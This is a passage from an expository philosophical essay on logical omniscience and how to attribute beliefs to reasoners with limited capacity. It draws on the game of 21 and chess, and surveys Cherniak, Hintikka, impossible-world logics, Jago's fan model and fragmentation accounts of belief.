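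Whichever direction the attributer takes, they can estimate the number of steps from the person's past behavior. If a player finds the win at 16 in game after game but does no better than chance at 13, an attributer can credit her with three plies of look-ahead and predict that she will win from 19 and do no better than chance at 10. These predictions could turn out false, so the attributer is measuring her look-ahead rather than crossing off beliefs after the fact.

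### What someone ought to believe and what the attributer would believe

With Dennett's method, an attributer asks what a person ought to believe. She could instead ask what she herself would believe in that person's place. Jago calls the first way of attributing beliefs normative and the second projective. The projective way goes back to W. V. Quine, who called attributing a belief "an essentially dramatic act". The attributer imagines being in the other person's state of mind and then says what would come naturally to her in that state. Dennett drew the distinction between the two ways in a 1987 survey of interpretivist views. Citing that survey, Fodor and Lepore report in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* that interpretivists agree that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, but that people cannot in practice do without talking about them.

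Stich defends a version of the projective view, on which we measure others against ourselves rather than an ideal. He compares Oscar with Otto, a junior employee who has to memorize a list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He cannot excuse himself by saying that he knew the instructions and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would suspect that he had not learned the list or had some sinister motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. According to Stich, we treat them differently because we can easily imagine ourselves missing Oscar's equation but cannot imagine ourselves ignoring the light.

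Stich also doubts that there is a general theory of what people ought to believe. Should Nixon have believed that he would not be impeached? Should a frog believe that there is a fly to its right, or only that there is food there? Stich argues that evolution does not settle such questions, because natural selection favors useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

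The projective view has trouble when the person attributing a belief and the person it is attributed to differ in skill. Jago imagines a chess expert who explains the rules to a novice. The novice then makes a legal but bad move that the expert would never have made. On the normative view, the novice ought to believe that some other move is better, because this follows from the rules and the position. On the projective view, the expert credits her with the same belief, because the expert would hold it in that position. Both views give the same wrong answer, and Jago notes that they would always agree if the attributer were a perfect reasoner.

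A novice can make the opposite mistake when judging an expert. Suppose an expert who knows the rule about multiples of 3 adds 2 to a total of 10, while a player who looks three plies ahead watches. If she assumes he believes what she would believe in that position, she will conclude that he was guessing.

In Jago's example, the natural thing for the expert to say is that the novice thought her move was the best one available. The expert would not believe this in the novice's place, and the novice ought not to believe it either. It is what someone might believe who knows the rules but cannot follow their consequences very far. (She may also have had no view about which move was best and simply picked one, so the expert should not infer the belief from the move alone.)

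A defender of the projective view can say that the expert should imagine having the novice's limits as well as her position on the board. That is surely better advice, but to follow it the expert must estimate how far ahead the novice can see. The projective view therefore needs the same kind of measure that Jago found missing in Dennett's method. Experiments are needed to find out how well people adjust for another person's limits.

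### Cherniak's minimal rationality

Cherniak asks how rational someone must be to have beliefs at all. He begins with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that the opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed a fire would destroy it. Any theory of belief should explain how such predictions can succeed.

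The simplest theory on which belief requires no rationality holds that people believe exactly what they would affirm. Someone could then affirm that the photograph was in danger and that she wanted to save it, draw no conclusion, and stay in her chair. Holmes would have no grounds for expecting her to run to the hiding place, because he could predict nothing from her beliefs except what she would say.

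Now suppose that having beliefs required ideal rationality, so that a believer would take every action that she believed would tend to satisfy her desires. No human meets this standard. People are forgetful and careless, and even the most careful person has limited time and memory. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would fall short. Holmes would have to conclude that his opponent had no beliefs, and he again could not predict anything.

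People predict one another's actions from beliefs and desires, so Cherniak concludes that they must assume a level of rationality between none and perfect. His condition is that a person with certain beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

Cherniak concludes from this that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given what they believe and want. He imagines a man who is said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he will drown if the dam breaks. If the man never drew any useful conclusions, even here, he could not flee because of what he believed, and there would be no point in crediting him with these beliefs. A believer must also choose sensibly which conclusions to look for. Someone who spent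 all day inferring "p and p" from p, and then "p and p and p", would be making sound inferences but would not qualify as a believer.

Cherniak adds a limit on inappropriate acts, because even random behavior will sometimes be appropriate. In the game of 21, someone who picks moves by tossing a coin will make the winning move half the time at 19, 16, 13 and 10. Those are "some" of the appropriate actions, but they don't justify inferring that the coin-tosser believes the rules and wants to win. Half the time at 19, the coin-tosser also adds 1 and misses an immediate win. A believer must avoid enough such acts, and it must also be true that they would act appropriately in various circumstances that have not arisen.

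A similar condition applies to consistency. A believer must eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise in their beliefs, but need not eliminate all of them. Cherniak thinks inconsistencies are easy to explain. Sometimes the contradiction is too hard to find. At other times the beliefs come to mind in different situations, so the person never considers them together.

He also argues that even attempting ideal reasoning would be irrational, so we shouldn't demand it. The man below the dam would drown if he spent the afternoon working out the consequences of his beliefs about rain.

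### Is "some" precise enough to decide the chess case?

Dennett had already objected to standards of this kind in *Intentional Systems*. He asked what could justify choosing one level of rationality short of perfection over another, whether for all earthlings or for ten-year-old girls. He compared a theory of belief that allows a certain amount of error to chess with an extra rule that counts a game as legal if it has no more than k illegal moves.

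The comparison does not fit the missed win very well, because a player who misses a win breaks no rule of chess. One can play extremely badly within the rules, but someone who moves the pieces without any regard for them is not playing chess at all. Belief may be similar, in that someone must meet a minimum standard of rationality to count as a believer but can meet it and still reason very badly.

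Cherniak answers Dennett's question by appealing to psychology. People who attribute beliefs to others know roughly which inferences are easy, and they expect the easy ones to be made more often. They also know that someone can hold two beliefs without bringing them to mind together. Suppose a woman believes that the landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet, and also that she is playing it. It would be very strange if she were thinking of both beliefs and could not conclude that the landlord will be angry, but the failure is much less surprising if she has not brought them to mind together. What counts as enough inferences therefore depends on the person, and those attributing beliefs to her can work it out without laying down a rule.

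Cherniak acknowledges that the condition is vague. It requires no particular inference of a believer, except perhaps a core of obvious ones. He thinks vague claims can still be useful. Someone about to sit on an antique chair needs to know that it is fragile, and may not have time to find out exactly how much weight it can bear.

If believing something requires making only some of the inferences that follow from it, a chess player who misses a win can still believe the rules of chess. He moves the pieces legally, gets out of check, and takes an undefended queen, all of which require inferences from the rules. Dennett wrote in the 1970s that the more apparent irrationality we discover in someone, the weaker our grounds for crediting them with any beliefs. Cherniak replies that this is wrong once a person makes enough of the easier inferences. If an inference would take a human longer than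 the universe will last, failing to make it is no evidence against having beliefs. The same reasoning applies to people who accept the axioms of arithmetic but cannot tell whether some hard conjecture follows from them.

Cherniak's condition doesn't settle whether a chess player believes that the winning move wins, because he could satisfy it whether or not he makes that particular inference. To go further, someone attributing the belief has to rely on the theory of feasible inferences. The theory predicts that almost any player who knows the rules will see a mate in one move if he looks for it, and that no human will work out a win that takes hundreds of moves. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the player's skill and how much time he has. A club player who would find a win in ten minutes may be unable to find it in ten seconds.

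Even a perfect theory of feasible inferences would predict only which conclusions a player will reach, not whether she believes them beforehand. Cherniak describes an inference as adding a sentence to the set of things a person believes. Taken literally, this means that the player who faces 16 does not believe that adding 2 wins until she has made the inference, even if it is certain that she will make it. Jago, by contrast, takes what people would say within the time available, which in a game includes the time they have to move, as a good guide to what they already believe. If she has ten seconds and needs five, then even before she starts to think, she counts as believing that adding 2 wins.

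## Can a logic describe believers who do not see everything that follows?

Cherniak and Jago agree that people believe some, but not all, of what follows from their beliefs. Logicians have tried to make this exact, so that someone attributing beliefs could work out which consequences to include. Most began with the logic of knowledge and belief that Hintikka published in 1962. It formalizes the possible-worlds model and so makes every believer logically omniscient.

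### Two principles that produce omniscience

Write Bel p for "she believes that p". Write p → q for "if p then q", which logicians count as true whenever p is false or q is true. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace the problem to two principles. They state them for knowledge, and the versions for belief have the same form:

- Belief distributes over implication: if Bel(p → q) and Bel p, then Bel q.
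- People believe every theorem: if logic alone proves p, then Bel p.

In the game of 21, let p₁ be the rules, p₂ the fact that the total is 10, and q the claim that adding 2 wins. Since q follows from p₁ and p₂, p₁ → (p₂ → q) is a theorem, and by the second principle the player believes it. She also believes p₁, so by the first principle she believes p₂ → q. She believes p₂ too, so by the same principle she believes q. A conclusion that needs a thousand premises would take a thousand uses of the first principle, and the logic allows any number of uses.

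In small cases, the first principle is close to the truth. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of someone in Amsterdam who sees that it is raining and believes that she needs a raincoat whenever it rains. She will normally conclude that she needs one now, and take it. Solaki argues that a good model must describe people who miss distant consequences of their beliefs but not trivial ones.

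Solaki also lists weaker but still implausible principles that hold in Hintikka's logic. For instance, anyone who believes p also believes everything logically equivalent to p, and believes "p or q" for every q. A revised logic may remove one of these principles and leave the others.

Hintikka knew that real people fall short of his logic, and at first he defended it as an ideal. He held that it would be "indefensible" for a person to keep saying she does not know whether q if someone could show her, by an argument she would accept, that q follows from what she says she knows. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, objects that people would not accept every argument the logic relies on. Some sentences are too long for anyone to read, and some people reject certain rules of classical logic. If Hintikka dropped the condition that the person accept the argument, "indefensible"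 would mean only that there is a proof of q from what she knows. This gives no reason to think that she knows q, so a player at 10 who says she doesn't know whether adding 2 wins is telling the truth.

### Three early repairs

Hintikka mentioned, but did not favor, another reading of his logic, on which Bel p means only that p follows from what the person believes. According to *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque 2015), this became Levesque's notion of implicit belief. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) gives a separate logic for explicit belief, which is what a person actually believes.

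This logic uses situations in place of possible worlds. In a situation, a sentence can be neither true nor false, or both true and false. A person explicitly believes p if p is true in every situation that her beliefs leave open. She implicitly believes p if p is true in every possible world compatible with at least one of those situations.

Neither of the two principles holds for explicit belief. A situation in which p is neither true nor false does not make "p or not p" true, so people need not believe this theorem. In a situation where p is both true and false and q is not true, p → q is still true because p is false. People can therefore believe p and p → q without believing q.

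The drawback is that people in this model can miss even the most trivial steps. Suppose a player believes that the total is 19, and that if the total is 19, adding 2 wins. She need not believe that adding 2 wins. Jago points out that in any logic with such situations, she must still believe the odd claim that either adding 2 wins or the total both is and is not 19. Almost anyone who believed that would immediately rule out the second option and conclude that adding 2 wins.

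The model still overestimates what people can do in other respects, because it sets no limit on how many times they can apply some rules. For example, they can remove pairs of "not" from a sentence even if it contains more pairs than there are electrons in the universe. Levesque later worked with Klassen and McIlraith on a logic with many levels of belief, each allowing more effort than the last.

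*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) keeps possible worlds and adds, for each person, a set A of the sentences she is aware of. She believes p if and only if p is in A and is true in every world that her beliefs leave open. A theorem she is unaware of is therefore not one of her beliefs.

How well this works depends on what awareness is. On the most natural reading, a person is aware of a sentence if she has the concepts in it. This reading helps explain an example that Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt from Stalnaker in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*. Let p be the claim that England could avoid a war with France, and q the claim that England could avoid a nuclear war with France. William III of England could have known p, but he had no concept of nuclear war. So he could have known p without having any view about "p, and either q or not q", even though the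 two are logically equivalent.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo build a logic in which each sentence has a topic and each person grasps certain topics. A person is ignorant of whether p is true if she does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true in some of the worlds she leaves open and false in others. This describes William III well, but not a player who misses a win. The player at 10 grasps the topic of the sentence "adding 2 wins", and the sentence is true in every world compatible with the rules and the total. The logic therefore implies that she is not ignorant of whether adding 2 wins.

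Fagin and Halpern also consider a different reading, on which a person is aware of whatever she could work out within a given amount of time or memory. This reading describes the player better. But Jago objects that the filter then makes the rest of the definition unnecessary, since one could define belief directly as what she could work out within the limit. This reading also allows hardly any general rules about what belongs in A. Fagin and Halpern point out that a program might establish "p and q" within a certain time but not "q and p".

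A more recent logic, by Lorini and Song (2022), makes the filter less arbitrary. It computes the set A, what a person is aware of, from the base of beliefs she explicitly holds, so no one has to choose A by hand. It does not settle how many steps of reasoning she can take from that base.

Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, bases its account of belief on computer programs that typically store some sentences and have rules for deriving others from them. In his deduction model, a person believes p if she can derive p from her stored sentences with her own rules. If these rules are incomplete, she will believe some consequences of those sentences but not others.

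*Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates the need for the deduction model with two chess programs that decide there is no reason to play. They go wrong by assuming that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows everything that follows from them. On the deduction model, each program would instead work out what it and its opponent could derive with the rules of inference each actually has.

The trouble is that the model still lets people use their rules as often as they like. Suppose a player accepts the following:

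- Leaving 21 wins.
- If leaving 21 wins, then leaving 18 wins.
- If leaving 18 wins, then leaving 15 wins.
- If leaving 15 wins, then leaving 12 wins.

Suppose also that her only rule is modus ponens, which allows her to infer q from p and p → q. In the model, she then believes that leaving 12 wins. The only way to avoid this is to remove modus ponens, but then she could not infer that leaving 18 wins either. An incomplete set of rules is a good model of someone who cannot make a certain kind of inference. But this player can make every inference in the chain, and she runs out of time or loses track before she gets to the end.

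### Worlds in which logic fails

By 1975, Hintikka had changed his mind about the source of the problem. He still defined belief as truth in every world left open, but denied that all these worlds have to be possible. He thought people may have to take seriously "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Philosophers now call such options impossible worlds. Francesco Berto and Jago explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* that if possible worlds are ways things could have been, impossible worlds are ways they could not have been.

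The logician Veikko Rantala made Hintikka's idea precise with urn models. To find out whether a sentence is true, one draws people from an urn, once for each "someone" or "everyone" in the sentence. In an ordinary world, the urn contains the same people at every draw. In an impossible world, some may go missing between draws.

Jago illustrates this with a tiny world, an urn containing only Ann and Bob. Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws to check, and is true because of Ann. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three draws, and is false because Bob knows only himself and he does not know Ann. But if Ann goes missing before the third draw, the last "everyone" covers only Bob, and the sentence comes out true even though who knows whom has not changed. A person who can think only two draws ahead cannot tell this world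 from an ordinary one, so her beliefs may not rule it out.

Urn models do not limit reasoning with "and", "or" and "not", so Hintikka's measure could not explain the missed win at 10. Jago adds that the measure, like a cut-off on the length of justifications, does not distinguish between unrelated subjects. If a mathematician proves a theorem that takes ten draws to check, then in the model she also knows every consequence of what she knows, on any subject, that takes ten draws or fewer.

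Letting an impossible world be any list of sentences removes all these limits. The sentences on the list are the ones true at that world. Jago calls these open worlds, since no rule of inference has to hold in them. "The total is 19" and "if the total is 19, adding 2 wins" can then both be true at a world where "adding 2 wins" is not. This also avoids the odd belief about contradictory totals.

But if every list is allowed, we learn nothing from the model about how people reason. Halpern and Pucella explain why. Take any finite set of sentences, such as "bishops move diagonally" and "the total is 10". Suppose the only world a person leaves open is an impossible one where these sentences are true and nothing else is. She then believes these sentences and nothing else. Since this works for any such set, no principle about belief holds in all such models. The same is true of Fagin and Halpern's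 logic if it puts no restrictions on awareness.

Requiring people to leave open at least one world that really is possible rules out some of these models. Halpern and Pucella show that a person's beliefs must then be consistent with each other. The requirement excludes anyone whose beliefs contain a hidden contradiction, but it still allows people to miss that adding 2 at 19 wins.

Jago also shows that the model would give the same verdicts if each person's set of open worlds were replaced with a list of the sentences she believes. Hintikka's idea was that people learn by ruling out possibilities, but that idea no longer explains anything if the worlds are only a roundabout way to write down a list.

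### Why requiring obvious steps brings omniscience back

The natural compromise is to allow impossible worlds but exclude those that are obviously impossible. A person could then consider a world possible if it breaks the laws of logic subtly, but not if the total there is 19 and adding 2 doesn't make 21. Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, proves that no such model meets certain standard conditions. Under those conditions, attempts to describe moderately rational people instead describe either logically omniscient people or people who cannot make even the simplest inferences.

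If people can rule out every world with a one-step logical error, they can rule out every impossible world, and they are logically omniscient again. This is easiest to see if every world settles every question, so that for each sentence, either it or its negation is true there. Take a world where some premises are true but a consequence q is false, and go through a proof of q from these premises line by line. Since the premises are true and the last line is false, there must be a first false line. All the lines it depends on are true, and it follows from them by a single use of a rule. So any world that breaks the laws of logic breaks them in a single step somewhere.

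The player's chain of beliefs about the game of 21 works the same way. In a world where leaving 21 wins but leaving 12 does not, at least one link fails. Either leaving 21 wins and leaving 18 doesn't, or leaving 18 wins and leaving 15 doesn't, or leaving 15 wins and leaving 12 doesn't. If each link is obvious to her, she can rule out all three kinds of world.

Schwarz (2026) raises a related objection, using the chess move he made that allowed a mate in two. If he believed that an impossible situation in which the move was safe was possible, he asks what that situation was like. His opponent might have been unable to move the bishop to the square from which it threatened mate, or Schwarz might have had some further reply to the threat. But he knew that the bishop could move there, and he would have agreed with every other step in the explanation. He finds none of these answers plausible and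 concludes that he had trouble accessing information he already had.

Someone who accepts open worlds can answer that no step has to fail. The list of sentences for such a world can include the rules, the position and "this move is safe", but no sentence about what the bishop threatens. This is consistent, but the "situation" is then only a record of what Schwarz had and had not worked out, and doesn't explain why he stopped where he did.

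Jago replies to Bjerring that it is vague which steps are obvious. On his view, a bounded reasoner does miss an easy step somewhere, but we can't say of any particular step that she definitely misses it. For example, a player may definitely believe that leaving 21 wins and definitely not believe that leaving 12 wins, though we can't say exactly where in between her beliefs stop.

This describes many long chains of reasoning well. When a club player analyzes a difficult position, there may be no exact point at which he stops believing what follows. In the game of 21, however, an attributer may be able to find that point quite precisely. If a player wins from 16 in game after game but does no better than chance from 13, she is missing the step from leaving 18 to leaving 15. Jago could reply that this step is not obvious to her. But she might well find it obvious if someone asked her about it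 by itself, so the difficulty comes from its place in the chain.

### Jago's fan model

In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago models reasoning as a series of steps and counts them. The model is a tree of states, each of which is a set of sentences. An attributer builds and uses it as follows:

1. Put the person's minimal beliefs at the root. These are mainly what she has observed, including what she has heard others say.
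2. Choose the rules of inference that she can be expected to use.
3. From each state, draw a branch to a new state for every conclusion that she could add by using one rule once. The new state keeps all the old sentences and adds that conclusion.
4. Choose a number of steps, δ. She believes p if some path of δ steps from the root leads to a state that contains p.

In symbols, Bel p is defined as ◇^δ p, where each ◇ means "there is a next state in which". Someone with unlimited time could follow the branches forever, and if her rules were purely deductive, she would eventually reach all her commitments. Cutting the branches off at δ leaves a wedge like an open fan, which gives the model its name.

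Suppose a person's minimal beliefs are p, p → q, q → r and r → s, and her only rule is modus ponens. At the root, she can draw only one new conclusion, q. Once she has q, she can draw r, and once she has r, s. If δ is 2, she believes q and r but not s, which is three steps away.

If p, q, r and s stand for the claims that leaving 21, 18, 15 and 12 wins, the model describes a player of the game of 21 who has already accepted the links between these totals. It predicts that she will find the win from 13, where she needs to leave 15 (r), but miss it from 10, where she needs to leave 12 (s). If δ were 1, she would find the win from 16 but miss it from 13.

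To choose δ, Jago starts with something the person has done and looks for the smallest set of beliefs that would explain it. He then looks for the state nearest the root that contains all these beliefs, and δ is the number of steps from the root to that state. If a player's moves show that she believes r, for example, δ must be at least 2, and the attributer should also credit her with other conclusions she can reach in two steps. The model can therefore make predictions as well as describe what she has already done.

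### Two conclusions that nobody could reach in time

The definition has an odd effect when a person could reason about more than one thing. Suppose that she has a second chain of beliefs, a, a → b and b → c, which is unrelated to the first. She can now begin with either chain. There are four paths of two steps:

| First conclusion | Second conclusion | What she has concluded |
|---|---|---|
| q | r | q and r |
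| q | b | q and b |
| b | q | q and b |
| b | c | b and c |

The first path reaches r, so by definition she believes r. The last path reaches c, so she also believes c. But no two-step path reaches both. Reaching both would take four steps, and joining them into the single sentence "r and c" would take a fifth, if she had a rule for doing so.

Jago takes what a person would say in the time available as a good indicator of what she believes. She could give the right answer in two steps if asked about r, or if asked about c instead, so in this sense it is reasonable to credit her with both. But suppose she is playing on two boards at once and has time for only two steps before she has to move on both. In the model, she is credited with both winning moves, so anyone who relies on it will expect her to play them, even though she can find at most one.

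If she believed only what she would reach on every two-step path, she would believe nothing beyond what she started with, because the first path does not reach b or c and the last does not reach q or r. Someone predicting her moves needs to know which board she is thinking about. The tree represents this difference, since each path is a different way to use her time. The definition of belief does not preserve it, because it counts a conclusion as believed if any one path reaches it.

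### Where should the attributer stop counting?

The number of steps to a conclusion depends on which inference rules are allowed. If any valid argument counted as a single step, every commitment that follows from finitely many minimal beliefs would be one step away from the root, and a person with δ = 1 would be omniscient. Jago therefore has to leave some valid rules out.

Jago suggests choosing rules that match what people find easy. Most people find modus ponens easier than modus tollens, which allows one to infer "not p" from p → q and "not q". A system can represent this difference by including modus ponens as a rule but not modus tollens. In a standard system of this kind, it takes seven steps to prove that if p → q, then "not q" implies "not p". If the system included modus tollens instead, modus ponens would take more steps. Jago concedes that his model represents how hard the rules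 are but does not explain it.

The attributer therefore needs psychological evidence before she starts to count. For a computer program, she could use the rules its programmers gave it, but people are harder because a step that one person has to work out may be automatic for another. Learning also changes the count by adding to the minimal beliefs. Once a player has read that leaving a multiple of 3 wins, she can reach the winning move at 10 without going through the totals from 21 down.

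People also make invalid inferences. Suppose someone tells a student that he will fail if he doesn't work. He works hard, fails anyway, and is surprised. He may have wrongly inferred from the warning that he would pass, which a model could represent with a faulty rule. Or he may have sensibly believed that people who work hard usually pass. Jago recommends the second explanation unless there is strong evidence for the first, such as a text in which the person spells out the bad argument.

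The model also has to allow for people who reason further about some subjects than others. If δ is large enough to include a physicist's beliefs about quantum mechanics, it will also include conclusions about ethics that she has never considered.

Jago's solution is to link all sentences in a network, with more relevant sentences closer together. The attributer begins with the sentences that explain the person's behavior and sets a maximum distance from them. She then ignores any path that includes a sentence beyond this distance. For example, to explain why a woman changed out of her high heels after checking the weather, the attributer can ignore a path on which the woman first concludes that murder is wrong and then that she should not wear heels on icy days.

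This works well for a single explanation. In the example with two chains, an attributer who is interested only in r can leave out b and c, which avoids the problem of believing both. But if she later wants to explain what the physicist says about ethics, she will have to start again with different sentences and probably a different δ. The model then no longer assigns the physicist a single set of beliefs. Jago can accept this, since he agrees with Dennett that one can discern beliefs only by adopting a strategy of prediction. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks that a person has a single set of beliefs, regardless of who is attributing them.

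A third difficulty is that δ is a whole number. If δ is 2, the person in the example believes r and r → s but does not believe s. If δ is 3, she believes s as well. It sounds strange to say that someone believes r and r → s but not s, and stranger still that her belief in s should depend on whether δ is 2 or 3.

Jago compares this to a row of color patches that changes gradually from dark red to light orange. Any sharp line between red and orange would be artificial, but the patches at the two ends clearly differ in color. Similarly, two belief states one step apart are so similar that it feels odd to separate them, while a long chain of steps can lead to a very different state. Someone making a prediction may still have to draw a line somewhere, and where she draws it depends on what she wants to predict.

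An attributer can also avoid the sharp line by using a range. If a player's past games suggest that δ is between 2 and 4, the attributer can say that she believes what she can reach in two steps, that she does not believe what would take five or more, and that it is unsettled whether she believes what would take three or four. A range avoids the false precision of a single number, though its ends are somewhat arbitrary too. This may not matter much in practice, because predictions about a game usually have to allow for luck and inattention anyway.

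### Keeping present beliefs apart from later ones

The fan model counts a conclusion as a belief if the person could reach it in time. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), Bjerring and Skipper separate what people believe now from what they would believe after some reasoning. They argue that earlier models with impossible worlds do not solve the problem for ordinary people, who are logically competent but not omniscient.

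On their approach, a competent person can come to believe the obvious consequences of her beliefs with a little reasoning, but she need not believe them already. The formula ⟨n⟩Bel p means "after some n steps of reasoning, she believes p". If q follows from her beliefs in n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bel q is true, but Bel q may still be false. This escapes Bjerring's earlier dilemma because it does not require any beliefs to be closed under obvious steps. A person may believe p and p → q without yet believing q, and still be competent as long as she can get to q in one step.

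Solaki's thesis develops a similar idea in two models. One represents a step of reasoning as a move from one world to another. The other uses impossible worlds, and she extends it to track the resources that reasoning uses up.

The approach gives a clearer account of the two chains. With two steps available, the person can come to believe either r or c, but not both. In symbols, ⟨2⟩Bel r and ⟨2⟩Bel c are true, while ⟨2⟩(Bel r and Bel c) is false. Anyone attributing beliefs to the player with two boards needs to know this. Jago's tree contains the same information, so he could say this too if he stopped treating everything within reach as something she already believes.

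Jago and the dynamic logicians disagree about what to call a belief, but they may agree about everything the person can work out. The dynamic description fits Audi's distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. Someone who has not yet added up the digits of 112 is disposed to believe that it is not divisible by 3, and the dynamic approach can represent this without crediting her with the belief. The approach has more trouble with Cynthia, who seems to believe already that there are fewer than 101 beers in her fridge. If she has to infer this from a stored sentence about four bottles, it is one or two steps away, like many conclusions that nobody would say she already believes. To count it as a present belief, we have to include it among her starting beliefs, and the logic doesn't determine which unstored sentences belong there.

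Both approaches support the prediction that a player at 16 with time to think will add 2. Jago says that she believes adding 2 wins, while Bjerring and Skipper would say that she can come to believe it in a few steps. If her opponent makes her move at once, she may add 1. To account for this, Jago would have to lower δ, and the player would then no longer count as having the belief, even though only the time she has to move has changed. On Bjerring and Skipper's dynamic approach, her beliefs before she starts to think are the same in both cases, and the hurry only prevents her from adding to them.

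## Does the player lack information, or access to it?

Bjerring and Skipper would say that the player at 10 does not yet believe that adding 2 wins, but could come to believe it. On Stalnaker's account, she already has the information that adding 2 wins but lacks access to it. She has the information because adding 2 wins in every world compatible with the rules and the total.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square whose side is 2. The boy suggests 4, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, and then 3, which gives 9. Socrates leads him by questions to the right answer, the diagonal of the smaller square, and concludes that the boy had it in him all along. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that if the boy already had the answer, deduction seems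 unnecessary, yet Socrates used it to change his mind. Stalnaker can reply that deduction gives people access to information they already have, but the strength of this reply depends on what access is.

### Access comes in degrees and serves a purpose

In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), Stalnaker considers a simple machine that only answers questions. It stores some sentences and can compute answers that it has not stored. Stalnaker finds that even for this machine, it is harder than it looks to define belief as available information, meaning whatever the machine would answer if asked.

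One difficulty is that access comes in degrees. Most people can say almost immediately what 47 times 100 is, though few have memorized the answer. Hardly anyone can immediately name the prime factors of 75,563, but someone with a pencil and enough patience would find them (19, 41 and 97). Other questions take five seconds, a minute or an afternoon, and there is no obvious delay at which an answer stops being available.

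Access also depends on the question. Someone asked to find the prime factors of 1591 may need several minutes, but someone asked whether they are 43 and 37 needs little more than one multiplication. In the possible-worlds model, the same information answers both questions. Similarly, a chess player can often easily check a mate that someone else has pointed out but would struggle to find it alone.

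Finally, access depends on what the person is trying to do. A chess player may be able to use information to choose good moves but not to explain why they are good. Parikh treats saying "yes" to a question as one of the choices that show what a person believes. Someone who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry will usually take an umbrella, and will usually say "yes" when asked whether it is raining, but logic does not guarantee that she does both.

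Anyone who asks whether the player at 16 has access to the winning move therefore has to specify how long she has, what prompts her, and what she is supposed to do with the information. She has access to the move if she has ten seconds to choose, but not if she has only one.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, build such conditions into their description of a person's mind. They begin with the "reverse phone books" that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s, which list the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sort them by number. Someone who has a number and wants the name can find it quickly in the reverse book, but might have to read hundreds of pages of the ordinary one. The two books contain the same information but make it accessible for different purposes.

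Memory can work like this too. Jack has a neighbor, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions her name, he immediately says where she lives, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If Jack simply either believed or didn't believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we would expect him to answer both questions or neither.

Elga and Rayo's other main example is a puzzle: is there an English word that ends in the letters MT? Many people get stuck on this even though they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. Here is a simplified table for someone who is stuck:

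| What she is doing | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Using "dreamt" in an essay | "Dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in MT?" | The same |
| Looking for a word ending in MT, before "dreamt" occurs to her | Nothing that helps |

Elga and Rayo use an access table, in which each row pairs a kind of situation with the information a person can immediately use in it. The table doesn't depend on whether she has stored the information in that form. They compare her to a bookseller whose customers want their books quickly and don't care whether the books come from a warehouse or a printer.

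In Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), each row of the table contains a full set of credences that obey the laws of probability. A person should do what best serves her desires according to the row for her present situation. The last row for the stuck puzzler gives a low credence to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling, which explains why she doesn't write it down. This does not mean that she doubts the spelling, because Elga and Rayo hold that what a person believes depends on the whole table rather than a single row.

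If each situation had its own row, the table would only list what the person does in each, and would explain nothing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, among others, have raised this worry. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to describe them systematically. They do not require the rows to match parts of the mind or brain, so two creatures with very different brains could share a row.

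The player who looks three plies ahead can use the information about which move wins only when a win is at most three plies away, so a good table might have two rows for choosing a move, one for wins within that distance and one for wins beyond it. Separate rows for totals of 19, 16, 13 and 10 would be just as accurate but would hide the pattern. A single row for all totals would wrongly predict that she does as well at 10 as at 16.

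Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that no single belief state could replace such a table. One of Egan's friends was watching a film at home when the power went out, and went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. The friend was embarrassed when the computer didn't start, and would have said at any time that it ran on electricity. A belief state on which the computer is likely to work explains the trip upstairs, but to explain the embarrassment and what the friend would have said, we need one on which it isn't. Egan describes this as a failure to use information the friend had, rather than as ignorance.

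These cases strongly support relating information to situations. But Jack, the puzzler and Egan's friend had all learned what they needed beforehand, while the player at 10 never learned that adding 2 wins. Whether her case is like theirs depends on whether the same approach can explain why people miss consequences of what they know.

### Ignorance about what sentences express

Stalnaker wants to keep the possible-worlds model partly because of his account of belief. In *Inquiry* (1984), he holds that to believe something is, in part, to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose that q follows from p. Then q is true in every world where p is true, so anyone disposed to act in ways that would work if p were true is also disposed to act in ways that would work if p and q were both true. On this account, someone who believes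 p already believes q. The philosopher Daniel Greco points out that many people who reject the possible-worlds model accept this account of belief, and so face the same problem.

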